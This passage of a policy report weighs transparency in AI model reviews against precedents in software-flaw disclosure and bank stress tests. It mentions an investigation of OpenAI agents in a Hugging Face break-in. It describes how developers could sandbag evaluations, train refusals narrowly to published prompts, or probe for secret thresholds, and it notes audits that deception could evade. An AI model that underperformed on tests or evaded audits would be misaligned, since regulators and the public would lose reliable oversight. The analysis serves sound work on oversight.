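Cato defends this freedom because it avoids government licensing of auditors. The concern is reasonable because few organisations know enough to audit the most advanced models, and a slow or politically motivated licensing office could reduce that number further. Listed companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but a public oversight board inspects those auditors and investors can read their opinions. AI auditors under the accord are subject to neither check. A new California law creates a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This is a middle way, since the state can set a minimum level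 of competence while companies still choose whom to hire.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI also chose the outsiders who looked into the Hugging Face break-in. It invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. However, both published their own analysis in August 2026, alongside OpenAI's technical report.

METR called its work a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It described messages the agents had sent one another and gave its own judgement of their motives, which it could hardly have done without internal records from OpenAI. Readers could compare that judgement with the company's account. When an audit is private, a board committee that receives it can make the same comparison, but customers cannot.

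Publication also makes the choice of reviewer less worrying, because other researchers can criticise a lenient report. But the company can still influence the review by deciding which records to hand over, and it may ask to see a draft. Reviewers also have good reason to leave out some material, since raw records of an attack can contain working methods and private details about the victim. A published review is therefore most useful when the reviewers list the records they saw, state whether the company could change the text, and describe the kind of material they left out, none of which the accord requires of its auditors.

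METR may also have to testify because of its role. The FTC plans to demand testimony from METR as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central. METR's testimony would give the Commission a source other than the companies. It could also make companies more careful about which reviewers they invite and what they show them, particularly since OpenAI had no duty to invite anyone.

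## The US process for disclosing software flaws: a secret rule that was published

OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood publish what they found about its agents. The US government has also published the rule for one of its secret reviews, but only after a lawsuit and a damaging leak. Federal agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying and other hacking operations. ("Equities" are the agencies' competing interests.) Officials wrote the rule in 2010 and kept even its existence classified until 2014. The flaws and most of the decisions about them remain secret.

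### Why the government keeps some flaws

The process deals with "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. If the NSA finds one in a widely used program, it can use the flaw to break into a foreign government's computers. But the same flaw exposes every American hospital or bank that runs the program, and criminals may find it too. Telling the maker allows it to release a fix, which protects everyone who installs it, including the NSA's targets.

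Spies and defenders sometimes agree that a flaw should be disclosed. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel write in *After the Flood* (2026) that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to report them.

### A process that the public had to take on trust

In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use to encrypt traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, denied this. To support its denial, ODNI revealed that the government had a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws and that the process was "biased toward responsibly disclosing" them, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

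ODNI did not publish the rule. The government said that it reviewed flaws and that the reviews usually favoured disclosure, but the public could not check either claim. People who want to know how officials review covered frontier models are in a similar position today.

ODNI's assurance also left out that agencies had not been following the rule for years. Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found, and that it did so internally. The other agencies and the National Security Council were not taking part as the rule required. Secrecy may not have caused this failure, but it hid it, because nobody outside the government could complain that agencies were ignoring a rule whose existence was classified.

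### From the lawsuit to the charter

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested records about the process on 6 May 2014 and sued ODNI and the NSA on 1 July. In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2014), EFF asked for expedited processing, as Protect Democracy would twelve years later.

That December, ODNI (2014) released three redacted documents, citing the three exemptions that the government now claims for the covered-model framework and a fourth for personal privacy. EFF complained that none of the early documents seemed newer than 2010, although the White House said it had "reinvigorated" the process in spring 2014. EFF could not tell whether officials had improved their practice without writing a new rule.

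In 2015 the government released the rule with large sections blacked out, including the steps agencies follow to evaluate a flaw, according to Threatpost. The government also blacked out every reference to "offensive" use of flaws. EFF noted that the government claimed even admitting to such use would damage national security. EFF responded with a brief citing many public statements by officials, and in January 2016 the government released a nearly complete version.

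EFF says the government released the text in January in response to EFF's briefs, while Softpedia's *The EFF and the NSA are caught in a heated legal battle* reports that a court ordered the release. EFF's account fits the court record better, because the judge did not rule on the document until March. By then the document was the only one still in dispute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2016). EFF already had most of the text, and Judge Richard Seeborg upheld the remaining redactions after reading the document in private. He found that officials had not already made those passages public, and he let the NSA withhold the names of individuals and small government units as part of internal deliberations, Courthouse News reported.

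This history is only partly encouraging for Protect Democracy. It shows that the government may release much of a document it first called too dangerous to disclose. But EFF could quote official statements about the process, while the current administration has said very little on the record about the covered-model framework, and courts generally do not treat remarks by unnamed officials as official disclosure.

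A leak provided the final push for publication. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began releasing top-secret NSA attack tools, which led to demands for more openness about how the government handles flaws, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). Attackers then used leaked government tools against victims in the United States and abroad. On 15 November 2017, the first Trump administration published a revised, unclassified charter on the White House website. The Washington Times (2017) called this the government's first public explanation of the process. That description overlooks the text EFF had obtained almost two years earlier.

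### What the charter made public

The charter covers most of what a reader would need to follow a typical case.

| Subject | What the public can read |
| --- | --- |
| Members | Ten departments and agencies, including the CIA, Defense (which includes the NSA), Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy and State, with the NSA as secretariat |
| Criteria | How widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, whether a fix is feasible, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement |
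| Steps | The agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation, the others respond, and a review board votes if they cannot agree |
| Timelines | One business day to notify the other agencies, five for them to respond, and seven to tell the vendor after a decision to disclose |
| Appeals | An agency that disputes the board's decision can take it to the National Security Council |
| Reporting | An annual report on the process |

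If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year. It must also decide again within one business day if it learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting the flaw. The charter states that disclosure is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases".

Besides full disclosure and complete secrecy, the board can tell only selected organisations about a flaw, limit how the government uses it, or inform the vendor by "indirect means", which the document does not explain. Telling selected organisations resembles giving trusted partners early access to a covered model.

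The government still keeps secret which flaws it holds, how each agency voted and why. It has an obvious reason not to name the flaws it keeps, since vendors would fix them and attackers would try to use them. The charter lists the criteria officials consider but not how much weight each carries, so readers cannot predict what officials will decide.

New America's Open Technology Institute had campaigned to reform what it called a "highly secretive process". It welcomed the charter's release in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017).

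### The first public count

In December 2019, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to report on the process every year. Under section 3316a of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the intelligence committees get a classified report stating how many flaws agencies submitted for review, how many they disclosed and how many they excluded from review. An unclassified appendix has to give only the number disclosed and how many of those are known to have been patched. In March 2022, Congress required that the appendix be published.

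The first published appendix covers fiscal year 2023. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, posted it as the Biden administration was ending. According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws, including 29 new submissions and 10 from earlier years that it had reconsidered.

These figures cannot confirm the government's claim that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews, because they don't include the number reviewed. If the 29 new disclosures were 90% of that year's new submissions, the board kept about three flaws secret, but if they were half, it kept 29 secret. Even the true percentage could mislead, because one flaw in a common operating system may matter more than a dozen in obscure programs.

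The appendix does not give the number of flaws patched, which ODNI says is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. Disclosure helps users only if the vendor writes a fix and people install it, so this number would come closest to measuring the benefit. Congress had ordered ODNI to report the number, but the section does not require anyone to collect it.

The ten reconsidered flaws are more informative because they show that the board sometimes reverses itself, but the appendix doesn't say how long the board had kept them secret or why it changed its mind. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who once advised a federal cyber review board, told Zero Day that officials must have decided at each earlier review that the risk had not grown enough to stop using the flaws. If officials disclosed the ten because other attackers had found them, the public would learn something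 about how long such secrets last.

Zero Day reports that ODNI should have produced appendices going back to 2018 but had released only the one for 2023. No later count appears to be public.

### Did publication cause harm or change behaviour?

There seems to be no public evidence that publishing the rule harmed security, such as an operation that failed or a flaw that the government lost because foreign agencies could read the charter. This is weak reassurance, since the government would probably keep such harm secret. The charter itself is slightly better evidence, because in 2017 a new administration with access to the classified record chose to publish more than its predecessor had given EFF. It would have had little reason to do so if the earlier release had caused serious damage.

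There is also no evidence that publication changed agencies' decisions. According to Softpedia, the NSA said in November 2015 that it disclosed 91% of the flaws its researchers found. That was two months before the nearly complete text came out. The government's later figure of more than 90% counts flaws that go through the joint review, so the two percentages may measure different things. Neither shows whether agencies began disclosing more flaws or disclosing them sooner.

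The 2010 version of the rule emphasised the government's interests, while the 2017 charter gives priority to the public's interest unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding" reason to use a flaw. The charter also put the National Security Council in charge. Publication may have encouraged these changes, but the Shadow Brokers leak or the change of administration may also have done so.

Publication made it easier for Congress to set public reporting duties. The 2019 statute identifies the charter by date and cites its paragraph on exclusions. Congress can also legislate about classified documents, but the public would then struggle to understand what the agencies must report.

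### What critics still object to

The exclusions are the largest gap in the process. The board does not review flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government under a memorandum that restricts their use. Sellers usually demand non-disclosure agreements so they can sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption covers flaws that other buyers are especially likely to have, which is a reason to review them more carefully.

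The government has a practical argument for the exemption. A seller that expected the board to disclose the flaws it sold would stop selling to American agencies, and others would still know about those flaws. Agencies also have to report excluded flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there are. The U.S. Code's *Annual reports on certain cyber vulnerabilities procured by intelligence community* separately requires an annual report on flaws that intelligence agencies buy, although the report may be classified. These checks let insiders, but not the public, see how large the exemption is.

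Critics also worry about who makes the decisions. Only government agencies have a vote, and civil liberties groups objected in 2016 that nobody on the board represented the public. A Wyden aide told Zero Day that the public still doesn't know how often agencies that use flaws outvote those that defend against them, or how often an appeal settles the matter. The government could publish annual totals for both without identifying individual flaws.

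Moussouris doubts that officials can judge the risk reliably. She said that even Microsoft finds it hard to trace where other companies have built its code into medical devices or banking machines, and that a government board knows less than the vendor does.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who released the charter, defended keeping some flaws secret, arguing that the government may need them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", as quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). He called weighing the risks and benefits a vital federal responsibility. This is a good argument for having a process, but it does not address the complaint that outsiders cannot tell how well it works.

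The charter is also only a policy, so a president can change it. Healey told Zero Day that the Trump administration might make secrecy the default and require a reason to disclose. According to Zero Day, officials would have to notify the intelligence committees of a change. The duty in the U.S. Code is narrower. It covers changes in how intelligence agencies decide whether to submit a flaw, but not changes in how the board weighs one.

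#### AI and the shrinking life of a secret flaw

The case for keeping a flaw depends on how long it will stay secret. Zero Day cites a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that one set of flaws available to the US government generally stayed secret for seven years or more. AI models may have shortened that period considerably. In November 2026 Anthropic wrote that a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic now normally gives vendors 30 days before it publishes a serious flaw, down from 90. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, plans to reach 30 days by January 2028.

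Daniel and Healey argue that the government's process must change because AI will soon help people find many more flaws. Reconsidering a flaw once a year looks slow if rivals can find the same flaw within weeks. Outsiders can make this argument in detail because the charter lists the chance of rediscovery among its criteria and sets out how often flaws are reconsidered.

### How far the comparison with AI model review goes

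The NSA has a central role in both reviews, and the government can describe both procedures without revealing the most dangerous information. It published the members, criteria, deadlines and appeals process of the software flaw review while keeping the flaws secret. It could do the same for the covered-model framework by naming the agencies involved, explaining how they choose trusted partners and stating whether a developer can appeal, without releasing the NSA's benchmark. This would probably be no more dangerous than admitting that the government uses software flaws for hacking.

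The comparison is weaker for information that comes from companies. The government already holds the flaws it reviews, so it doesn't need the vendor's consent and usually has no unreleased product to protect, whereas reviewers of AI models need the developer's consent and handle unreleased products. The non-disclosure exemption suggests how the government may respond when it depends on a private supplier, since in that case it promised sellers secrecy and gave up the joint review.

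The two processes also differ in how easily they can be gamed. A vendor cannot adjust a flaw to influence the board because it doesn't know the flaw exists, but an AI developer could tune a model to meet a published threshold. The charter is therefore a good precedent for publishing criteria in words, but not for publishing exact scores.

The two reviews may also overlap if a government tester uses a covered model to find a new flaw in another company's software. The charter would normally require the tester's agency to submit the flaw for review. But if the developer's confidentiality terms restrict what the government may do with discoveries from testing, officials might treat the flaw as exempt. Outsiders cannot tell whether the covered-model framework allows this, because they cannot read those terms. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) complained that Executive Order 14409 does not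 address how flaws found by AI will reach defenders.

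## Bank stress tests: whether to reveal the examiner's model

The government published its criteria for software flaws but not how much weight each one carries. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, faced a similar choice about its yearly test of large banks. For years it published the results and a general description of its method, but not the full equations it used to predict losses on a bank's loans. It published the models in October 2025, under pressure from a lawsuit by the banks. By then, economists had developed a theory of when an examiner should reveal its model, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI tests.

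### How the test works

Each year the Fed invents a severe recession and estimates what it would do to every large bank. In the 2026 version, which covered 32 banks, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed's models apply this scenario to each bank's loans and investments and project its income, balance sheet and capital over nine quarters, as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Framework and Model Methodology* explains.

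Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The test's main result is a capital ratio, which is capital as a share of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the imaginary recession, that drop of three percentage points largely determines its "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold in ordinary times. Banks find capital expensive, so they care a great deal about how the models treat their assets.

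Publishing the results carries a different risk from publishing the models. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) describes how disclosure can destroy banks' opportunities to share risk. Two banks might agree to cover each other's losses if neither knows which is weaker, but the stronger bank would refuse once the test results revealed this. In other cases, banks will share risk only if the regulator discloses some information.

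The dispute between the Fed and the banks was about the models. A bank that knows the equations can buy assets whose losses the model underestimates. It can also temporarily make its balance sheet look safer, or buy hedges (investments that offset a loss) that it could not maintain in a real crisis. Fed governor Michael Barr, who used to lead its bank supervision, described these tactics in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He also warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks stop developing their own ways of measuring risk and manage their risk to suit the Fed's models. If they all buy assets that look safe under those models, one error could hurt many banks at once.

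Secrecy also hides errors. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec argues that no one can independently verify how well confidential models perform. He uses data from the 2008 financial crisis to show how inaccurate, secret models could lead banks to misallocate their resources.

### The compromise of 2019

Until 2018 the Fed gave only a broad description of its models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In February 2019 it adopted a middle course, which it said would improve public understanding while maintaining its ability to test banks independently (Federal Reserve (2019) announcement). The first new disclosures followed in March and had three parts, as the Federal Reserve (2019) set out at the time:

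- fuller descriptions of the models
- ranges of loss rates for loans grouped by their risk characteristics
- portfolios of hypothetical loans, with the losses the models projected for them

The Fed began with loss rates for corporate loans and credit cards, which together accounted for about half the loan losses projected in the 2018 test. It planned to add two more models in 2020.

The hypothetical portfolios let a bank run its own model on the same loans and see whether the Fed projected higher losses. The bank could then estimate how the Fed would treat an ordinary set of credit card loans. But it could not work out the exact result for an unusual mix of assets, which it would need to exploit a weakness in the Fed's equations.

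Outside researchers could make the same comparison. They could see that a projected loss looked implausible, but without the full equations they could not find out which assumption had caused it. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2020) therefore went too far in claiming that its disclosures let the public evaluate the test's "fundamental soundness".

Banks wanted more information, but Barr thought they already had enough. He said in a 2025 speech, quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, that they were "far from uninformed".

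### From the lawsuit to published models

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comment on major changes to make its stress tests more transparent and the capital requirements less volatile. The announcement's title attributed the change to an "evolving legal landscape" (cited in Federal Reserve, 2025). Banking trade groups sued the Fed the same month. In May 2025 the two sides agreed to pause the case, and the Fed committed to disclosing its models in full by 30 September (*Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*).

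The proposals came on 24 October, about three weeks after that date. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Michelle Bowman (2025), who had succeeded Barr as the Fed's head of supervision, said they covered all the models that determine banks' hypothetical losses and revenues. The Fed also asked for comment on how it designs its scenarios and on the imaginary recession for 2026.

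Supporters argued that criticism would improve the test. Governor Stephen Miran said it had "not yet faced the rigorous testing that disclosure and public comment will provide" (American Banker, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*). Bowman later emphasised fairness and predictability, saying the new rules would end an "opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*).

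Barr voted against the proposals. Besides the risks of gaming and monoculture, he expected public comment to push capital requirements down, because banks would object to assumptions that raised their requirements and keep quiet about those that were too lenient. He calculated that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equal to roughly $115 billion of capital. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue model relies on banks' own estimates of some income and costs, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic.

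His warning about one-way comments is persuasive, since banks have the money and the motive to read hundreds of pages of equations and few members of the public do. However, the $115 billion estimate measures the effect of changing the models, not of publishing them, and the Fed could have published its old, stricter ones.

Barr also objected to the Fed publishing the models at the same time as it asked for comments on whether publication was a good idea. If the comments had shown that publication would do more harm than good, the Fed could not have undone the disclosure until the models changed materially.

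#### What the Fed decided in 2026

The new process soon caused a delay. In February 2026 the Fed voted to leave each bank's stress capital buffer unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that took account of public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). It still ran the 2026 test, mostly with the 2025 models, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). Barr dissented, and in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) he called the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted. Under the freeze, a bank that had taken on more risk since its last test would not have to hold more capital for it that year.

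The final scenarios for 2026 were substantially similar to those the Fed proposed in October, so banks knew roughly what the hypothetical recession would look like more than three months in advance. The Fed made several changes in response to comments and newer financial data, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed finalised the reforms on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1. The Fed will ask for public comment every year on the scenarios and any material changes to the models. From 2028, it will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially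 affecting the total. Barr dissented again, saying the test would lack credibility.

One of the final rules may make gaming harder. Each year, the Fed will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks and count the larger loss. A bank that hedges against only one shock gains little, but it may see both in advance and hedge against each.

On 3 December the trade groups told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping their suit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). They had obtained far more than the people who sued for records about AI reviews or software flaws. Their position was stronger because the stress test sets a binding requirement that costs their members money. AI developers could not easily do the same, since the covered-model framework is voluntary.

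It is too early to tell how much banks will game the published models, because the 2027 test will be the first since publication to set new buffers. Barr noted that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

### A theory of secrecy and gaming

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, ask whether a regulator should reveal its model to the banks it tests. They argue that banks game the model if the regulator reveals it, but if it stays secret, they may avoid investments that would benefit society because they fear failing the test.

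Leitner and Williams show that regulators can solve the problem of underinvestment by keeping the model secret and making the test easier. Banks then worry less about failing and make more of the worthwhile investments. But the paper also shows that some disclosure may still be best, for example when banks have a high appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital does little harm to society.

An invented example, much simpler than the model in the paper, shows why risk appetite matters. A bank is considering two investments, and the regulator's model judges each one separately.

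- Factory loans would earn the bank 2 and benefit society by 4.
- A property gamble would earn the bank 3. If it passes the test, society can expect to lose 20.
- If either investment fails, the bank must raise capital at a cost of 12. That capital protects society from the gamble's losses.

The bank does not know the model, but it believes that the factory loans have a 20% chance of failing and the gamble an 80% chance. Its expected profit from the factory loans is 2 − 0.2 × 12 = −0.4, so secrecy deters it from making them, although they are good for society. Its expected profit from the gamble is 3 − 0.8 × 12 = −6.6, so secrecy also deters it from taking the harmful gamble.

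If the regulator publishes the whole model, the bank goes ahead with whatever it knows will pass. Society's expected gain from the factory loans is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and its expected loss from the gamble is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so on average it ends up 0.8 worse off.

Suppose the regulator keeps the model secret but makes the test easier, so that the chance of failing drops to 10% for the factory loans and 70% for the gamble. The loans are now worth 2 − 0.1 × 12 = 0.8 to the bank, so it makes them. It still avoids the gamble, and society gains 4. But a bank with a greater appetite for risk might value the gamble at 9 instead of 3. Under the easier test, the gamble is worth 9 − 0.7 × 12 = 0.6 to this bank, so it goes ahead, and the gamble passes 30% of the time. Society gains 4 from the loans and loses 6 from the gamble.

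The regulator can also keep the strict test and reveal only how its model treats factory loans. Either bank then makes factory loans whenever those loans will pass the test, and neither takes the gamble.

| Policy | Society's expected gain, cautious bank | Society's expected gain, risk-seeking bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict test, secret model | 0 | 0 |
| Strict test, published model | −0.8 | −0.8 |
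| Easier test, secret model | 4 | −2 |
| Strict test, only the treatment of factory loans published | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The easier test is best for the cautious bank, while partial disclosure is best for the risk-seeking one. The cost of a mistake also matters. If the gamble cost society 10 instead of 20, even full publication would produce a gain of 1.2 and beat strict secrecy. Partial disclosure works well here because the regulator knows that factory loans are always worthwhile. If some of them were bad, banks could use the published part of the model to find bad loans that would pass the test.

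Leitner and Williams also study the form that partial disclosure should take. Among "monotone" rules, where disclosure only increases or only decreases across the range of models the regulator might have, the best is a cutoff rule, which treats all models on one side of a line one way and all models on the other side another way. Without that restriction, the best disclosure is "single-peaked", rising to a maximum and then falling. A regulator would find such a rule hard to explain. Even a simple cutoff has a complication, because if a regulator speaks only when its model is lenient, banks will take its silence to mean that the model is strict.

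In its 2019 compromise, the Fed disclosed roughly how its models treated common kinds of loans. This reduced banks' fear of failing without letting them calculate the result for every possible portfolio.

### Criteria and questions in AI tests

A regulator can reveal a test's criteria (what it measures and which result matters) without revealing its questions (the particular tasks it uses). The Fed's loss models are closest to a third part of a test, the marking.

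| Part of the test | Banks | AI models | How knowing it could distort the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | The risks covered and the capital required | The abilities covered and the threshold | The bank or developer aims for the right side of the line |
| Questions | The imaginary recession | The tasks and prompts | A bank hedges against that recession, and a developer trains on those tasks |
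| Marking | The models that estimate losses | The scoring rules | A bank buys assets whose risk the model underestimates, and a developer fits the model's answers to the rules |

Publishing test questions does more damage in AI than in banking. A model can memorise the solution to a hacking challenge and fail at a slightly different one, so its score no longer measures general ability. This can happen by accident because developers collect much of their training text from the internet, whereas a bank that fits its portfolio to a recession scenario does so deliberately.

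In tests of dangerous capabilities, memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is, which could bring a harmless model into a government review. A developer that wanted to avoid a review would instead train its model to fail the published tasks while keeping the underlying ability. It could also train a model to refuse the exact prompts in a published safeguards test but not the same requests worded differently. Keeping the questions secret makes both memorisation and this kind of training harder.

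Publishing a threshold also has benefits. A developer that knows which level of cyber ability leads to a review can build stronger safeguards and a secure place for the model before it reaches that level. A developer that doesn't know the threshold might skip training that would help a model find and repair software flaws, for fear of a month's delay, much like the bank that avoids factory loans. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this, but outsiders would struggle to notice a capability that a company decided not to build.

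The danger of publishing a threshold is that a developer may aim just below it. If the developer does this by weakening the model's ability to attack computers, the risk falls, though perhaps while making the model less useful to defenders. The developer could also lower the score without weakening that ability, but this is much harder when the questions are secret, because the developer doesn't know which tasks the model has to fail. Publishing a threshold is therefore considerably safer if the testers keep their questions private.

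Some risk remains because a developer can write similar tasks and use them to estimate its model's score. The US order also lets developers ask whether a model qualifies for review, so a developer that could ask about many slightly different versions might find the classified threshold by trial and error. A threshold described in words, like OpenAI's, gives developers no exact score to aim for.

#### Where the comparison with banks fails

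The two conditions under which Leitner and Williams favour disclosure conflict for AI. Developers racing to release models may have a high appetite for risk, which favours some disclosure. But disclosure is also more attractive when a shortfall does little harm, and wrongly clearing a model that can attack hospitals or power grids could do great harm. Whether to publish an AI threshold therefore depends on the relative size of these two effects, and nobody has measured either of them for AI.

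Large banks have to take the Fed's test, but an AI developer that fears a secret test can, at least formally, decline to take it. Secrecy may therefore reduce participation as well as worthwhile investment. Banks also know that a bad result will raise their capital requirement. If developers don't know what officials do with an alarming result, some may ignore the test and others may become too cautious.

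AI developers have less control over what a model learns than banks have over their assets, which they choose and can usually sell. Developers often discover a model's abilities only by testing it after training. This makes it harder for them to game a test precisely, but they may also cross a threshold without intending to, so advance notice of the threshold is more valuable to them than to a bank.

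Making the test easier is also a less attractive option for regulators in AI than in banking. An easier bank test leads to somewhat smaller capital buffers, while an easier test of AI capabilities raises the threshold for review, so more models with dangerous abilities would not be reviewed at all.

Barr's point that the Fed cannot take back a published model applies only partly to AI tests. Testers have to replace many questions anyway, because new models soon solve nearly all of them. Once a question no longer distinguishes between models, testers can publish it with little loss to measurement, provided it contains nothing hazardous. The banking theory, which deals with how the tested party behaves, has no equivalent condition.

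## Ways to publish methods, criteria and results without hazardous detail

Testers lose little by publishing a retired question, but readers need to know how the test worked to judge a current result. Most of that information is harmless. Researchers have shown this in most detail for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, whose questions are among the most dangerous to release.

### What readers need to judge a test

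McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should report about these tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their standard has 28 criteria, though some are alternatives, such as the separate rules for human and automated graders. The criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** what the test measures, which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and an example question with an answer
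- **Construction and scoring:** the number and format of the questions, who wrote the marking scheme, and how well graders agreed
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they drew out its abilities
- **Performance:** typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions
- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, or another comparison if there is no human one
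- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, predictions about future performance, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements

A developer earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting its full requirements. For example, it must at least say which version of the model it tested. If it tested only an earlier version, full credit also requires an estimate of how that version's abilities differ from those of the released model.

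Few of these items are hazardous, and the riskiest are the example question and the details of elicitation. STREAM includes an invented example that asks for a protocol to enhance a pathogen, with the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see that the test requires a long, detailed plan, and can learn from a note that the question is of about average difficulty. When redaction is not enough, the developer can, without losing points, show the details to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and include that body's statement in its report.

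The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar role for outsiders, who check how a developer ran its own tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. These checks are useful, but they cannot show what a different test would have found.

STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for an honest account of a bad test. Readers could at least see that the test was bad.

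#### How much developers reported

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), written by three of STREAM's authors, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the paper measured existing habits, not willingness to comply. Of the 23 criteria it counted, eight were met in full by at least one report and another eight only in part. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

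Coverage of individual tests was patchier. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19.

OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1. It disclosed that it had used a version with one correct answer per question, but did not explain how this might affect the result. When the test's makers asked both models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the omission had hidden real progress. A sentence explaining that the single-answer format was easier would have warned readers without helping anyone make a weapon.

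These findings date from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. A newer format, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), fills in its fields from existing sources, which should make such checks easier to repeat. Government testers could also borrow from *Audit Cards* (2025), a format for describing the circumstances of an audit, such as the computing power and data the auditors had.

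### How much confidence an audit can support

Even with a complete report, readers have to trust whoever wrote it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone cannot solve this problem, because many details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions with one of four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much readers can rely on those conclusions.

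| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, querying several versions of a model with filters on or off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with deeper access, samples of logs and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
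| 3, high | Years, with full access to models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

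In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if companies adopted the scheme. However, they want alternatives to the usual arrangement in which a company pays its own auditor.

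A government could publish the assurance level of a review without giving attackers anything useful. The 30-day US review would be a level 1 audit, judging by its length alone. Publishing that level would tell the public that an all-clear meant only that standard tests had found nothing alarming, and that the company could still be hiding something. The signatories of the White House accord could also state which level their new auditors will work to.

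The levels rate the auditor's confidence, not the model's safety, so a level 3 audit could show with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to state the model version and safety settings it covers, and to expire when these change materially. This would stop a company from advertising an old audit alongside a new model.

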